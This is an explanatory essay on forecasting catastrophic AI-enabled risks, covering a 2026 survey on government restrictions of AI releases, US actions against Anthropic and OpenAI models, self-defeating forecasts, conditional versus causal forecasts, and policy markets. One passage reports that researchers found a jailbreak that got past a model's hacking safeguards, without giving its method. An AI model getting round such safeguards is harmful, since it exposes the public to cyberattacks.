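The political disagreement is also far easier to settle. If governments and companies adopt the safeguards by the deadline, that favours the optimist's forecast of adoption by 9 to 1, and if they don't, it favours the pessimist's by the same ratio. By contrast, a year without an epidemic favours a total probability of 0.49% over one of 1.17% by a factor of only 1.007.

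### Will governments restrict AI releases?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI model's first public release for safety reasons. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

Forecasters who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model in April because of the model's hacking ability. They took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and thought the EU might act first, using AI Act powers that took effect in August 2026. Forecasters who expected a late restriction argued that companies' voluntary restraint takes the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than its release.

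On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, and that Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Reports attributed the decision to a jailbreak, found by Amazon researchers, that got past Fable's safeguards against hacking. This was a warning event, with no deaths and no attack.

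The institute ruled that the order did not count because the question covered restrictions on a model's release, and Anthropic had already released Fable to the public on 9 June. The ruling follows the criteria, but it meant that the question's result did not reflect a government cutting off everyone's access to two of the world's most capable models.

Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had worked with it on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts, and that Fable returned the next day. By then, the administration had also asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) calls this the first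 time that the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI complied on 26 June but objected that such a process should not become the long-term default. The public got the model on 9 July, after the administration had approved a broad release (Quartz, 2026).

On a literal reading, GPT-5.6 probably does not count, because the government made a request and the institute's wording calls for a directive. An executive order of 2 June had also disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. However, the restriction did come before the public release and was about dangerous capabilities. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just watched the government shut off Anthropic's models. The institute said it would watch the case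 and does not appear to have published a ruling. If GPT-5.6 does count, an event to which the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 happened 16 days after the survey closed.

The official response has since become harder to observe. The June order asked companies to submit new models up to 30 days before release, and the White House finished the rules for these submissions in August but kept them secret. Neither side has to publish the results or say that a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) still could not say in *The Many Open Questions* which models the rules cover. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress critique, so the two sources are not independent.) If officials quietly persuaded a company to hold back a model, a forecasting question might resolve as "no" because nobody outside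 knew.

Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that Washington has asked the two companies not to give new models to the UK's testing institute until the US has reviewed them. This makes a British restriction less likely to come before an American one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the White House accord of September commits companies to internal oversight teams, outside auditors and board committees, but is voluntary and names no common auditor.

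*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that its chief executive said he might delay it further in January. This supports the forecasters who expected voluntary restraint by companies to replace state action, but it can't settle the LEAP question because no government was involved.

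The federal response could change again when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) find it unclear what form the Democrats' AI policy will take, and think that states may move faster. LEAP's 50% is best read as a forecast of formal orders against new models. It is a poor guide to the chance of any official response, since the US government had intervened in two companies' releases within weeks of the survey.

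### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

Official responses can also depend on the forecast itself. Suppose a ministry will impose the whole package of safeguards only if a panel's published forecast reaches 1%. The risk is 1.25% without the safeguards and 0.4% with them. Any forecast of 1% or more will then be too high, because the ministry will act, and any forecast below 1% will be too low, because it won't.

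A more gradual response does allow a consistent answer. Let the chance that the ministry acts rise in proportion to the published forecast p, from zero at 0% to certainty at 1.25%. The panel then needs

p = 1.25% − 0.85% × (p / 1.25%), which gives p = 0.74%.

If the panel reports 0.74%, the ministry acts about 60% of the time, and the average risk matches the reported figure. But the panel now spends its effort guessing how officials will react to its report, and the risk it reports is lower than the risk it expects if they do nothing.

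Such forecasts are also hard to score. Suppose a forecaster publishes a 40% chance that attackers will use a newly found software flaw to do $1 billion of damage this year. Companies read the warning and repair their systems, and no such attack happens. The forecaster's Brier penalty is 0.4², or 0.16, while a rival who said 5% gets 0.0025. The rival may have foreseen the repairs or missed the danger, and the score would be the same either way.

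It is fairer to collect two conditional forecasts and score only the one whose condition comes true. A forecaster might say 40% without repairs and 3% with them. If companies make the repairs and the event does not happen, the 3% gets a penalty of 0.0009 and the 40% is never tested. A forecaster who is sure that companies will make the repairs could therefore write 90% instead of 40% without raising the penalty, and one who wants the repairs to happen has a reason to do so.

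Organisers can reduce this problem by scoring forecasts on outcomes that the response doesn't prevent. If a fifth of companies fail to make the repairs, the number of break-ins at those companies is evidence about the danger. Foiled attempts are also evidence. In September 2026, according to CBS News, Anthropic reported that it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use its Claude models for research that could have led to biological weapons. A panel could forecast how many such cases a company will report next year, though better detection would raise that count even if the number of attempts stayed the same.

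Organisers can also seal some forecasts until the deadline, publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint when each forecast is made. A sealed forecast can't influence anyone, so an ordinary score is fair. Sealing suits the short-run questions used to test forecasters, but not forecasts of real dangers, because officials couldn't act on a sealed warning.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

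The US government held back GPT-5.6 because officials thought it might be dangerous. Forecasters should therefore give a higher chance of a major cyberattack in a year when the government restricts a release than in a year when it doesn't. Those forecasts would be correct, but they wouldn't be evidence that restrictions cause attacks.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event when a condition holds, whereas a causal forecast gives the effect of bringing that condition about. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a bad economy may help the opposition win an election and then continue after the vote, so a forecaster can rightly expect a worse economy if the opposition wins, even if its policies do no harm.

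With safeguards, the difference can reverse the conclusion. In this invented example, the danger from AI has a 30% chance of being high and a 70% chance of being low. Governments adopt safeguards in 80% of high-danger cases and 20% of low-danger cases, and the safeguards always cut the risk by two-thirds.

| Yearly risk of a large epidemic | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
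| Danger is high | 1% | 3% |
| Danger is low | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Conditional forecast | 0.67% | 0.56% |
| Causal forecast | 0.37% | 1.11% |

Governments adopt safeguards in 38 out of 100 cases, and the danger is high in 24 of those. With safeguards, the risk of an epidemic is 1% when the danger is high and 0.1% when it is low, so the conditional forecast is (24 × 1% + 14 × 0.1%) / 38, or 0.67%. The danger is high in only 6 of the 62 cases without safeguards, and the conditional forecast for those cases is 0.56%. A minister who compared the two forecasts would conclude that safeguards make epidemics more likely. The causal forecast applies each policy to all 100 cases, and the risk falls from 1.11% without safeguards to 0.37% with them.

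The 2025 biorisk study is less prone to this error than most, because it specified what AI could do before asking about safeguards. Experts who are already assuming that half of non-experts can make influenza learn little more about the danger from hearing that governments have acted. But they might still infer that governments able to pass a screening law together are probably also better at containing outbreaks, in which case the 0.4% would partly reflect competent government as well as the safeguards.

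An organiser can ask for a causal forecast directly by telling forecasters to assume that the measure takes effect now and everything else stays the same, as Karger and colleagues did for pandemic policies. No outcome can settle such a question, because the policy is either adopted or not and nobody can observe the alternative. The institute's staff suggested to Astral Codex Ten that a causal forecast could instead be built from many conditional ones. The forecaster conditions on factors that might influence both the policy and the disaster, such as the level of AI capability or a recent attack, and compares cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. AI models could forecast them all for about $8,000, but they are weak on conditional questions, so their answers are doubtful for now. The method also fails if the forecaster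 leaves out an important factor.

To test it, the institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what the decision caused, then compare that with the models' forecasts. The game is much simpler than the real world, but it should at least show whether a model confuses the two kinds of question.

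### Markets that advise on policy

Robin Hanson has also proposed that governments choose policies with markets. In the system he calls futarchy, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy whenever traders clearly expected it to raise that measure. For a law on DNA screening, an exchange could list two contracts on a large epidemic, one that applies if the law passes and one that applies if it fails. If the first contract trades at a lower price than the second, the law looks worthwhile. Once the legislature has voted, the exchange cancels all trades in the contract whose condition was not met and refunds the money.

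Critics, including the blogger Dynomight, object that these prices are conditional forecasts. In the example above, well-informed traders would price an epidemic at 0.67 cents with safeguards and 0.56 cents without them, so a government that followed the market would reject safeguards that cut the risk by two-thirds.

Hanson argues that the decision distorts prices only when it reveals something about the danger that traders did not know. He would let officials trade, so that prices include what they know, and announce the timing of the decision shortly beforehand. These measures are reasonable for a city choosing where to build a stadium, but poorly suited to catastrophic misuse, where much of the best evidence is secret and US law forbids officials to trade on it.

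The practical difficulties of markets in rare disasters also get worse when contracts depend on whether a law passes. Because traders lose interest on money tied up for two years, a price can sit anywhere in a band 7.5 cents wide, which is much larger than a difference of 0.85 cents between two policies. Traders also have less incentive to correct prices, because their trades are refunded if the contract's condition isn't met. If the law has a 10% chance of passing, a trader who would gain $1,000 by correcting the "passes" contract gains only $100 on average, and the stake is locked up until the vote. A company that dislikes the law could cheaply move prices in a market with so little trading. Hanson argues that manipulators attract better-informed traders who profit from them, but this works only if the profit is large enough to be worth pursuing.

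### Deciding by lottery

A government can break the link between danger and policy by deciding some cases at random. Suppose it announces that it will decide 5% of cases by coin toss and cancel the trades in the rest. The result of a coin toss doesn't depend on the danger, so the prices in the earlier example would move to the causal figures, 0.37 cents and 1.11 cents. Because only one trade in twenty counts, the sponsor has to pay twenty times as much on those trades to keep traders interested. To learn which option is worse, the government has to take it in 2.5% of cases.

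This is hardly feasible for a single national law. With only one decision, there is a 95% chance that the exchange refunds every trade. A minister might also have to explain after an epidemic that DNA screening had been rejected at random.

Random assignment works better on many small decisions. A government that introduces screening could draw lots to choose which half of its DNA suppliers start in January and which half in July. Testers could then send both halves disguised orders for harmless but suspicious-looking sequences and count how many get through. A panel could forecast the result beforehand, and the outcome would settle the forecast within months. Because this measures only one stage of prevention, experts would still have to judge how much the catch rate lowers the risk of an epidemic, but they would no longer have to guess whether screening only appears to work because careful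 suppliers are the ones that adopt it.

### A template

A forecaster can state the assumed response in about ten lines. The numbers below are invented, except for the two risks, which are medians from the biorisk study.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Event | In 2028 people cause an epidemic, deliberately or by accident, that kills more than 100,000 |
| Date of forecast | 5 December 2026 |
| Assumed AI ability | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus |
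| Prevention | 20% chance that by the end of 2027 the major economies require DNA-order screening, and frontier models are closed and protected against jailbreaks |
| Rules after a warning | Included above: 15 of the 20 points are cases where a smaller attack prompts the measures |
| Containment | Governments stop 60% of outbreaks before 100,000 deaths, with or without the measures |
| Risk with the measures | 0.4% (a 1% chance of an outbreak × 40% not contained) |
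| Risk without them | 1.25% (a 3.1% chance of an outbreak × 40% not contained) |
| Overall forecast | 0.2 × 0.4% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 1.08% |
| Kind of forecast | Causal: the measures change and everything else stays the same |
| Effect of publishing it | None assumed |
| Revise if | A major economy passes a screening law, or a smaller attack occurs |

Readers who disagree about politics can then use their own numbers. Someone who thinks the measures are 60% likely gets an overall forecast of 0.74%. Someone who keeps the 20% estimate but expects governments to contain only 30% of outbreaks multiplies both risks by 0.7/0.4 and gets 1.89%.
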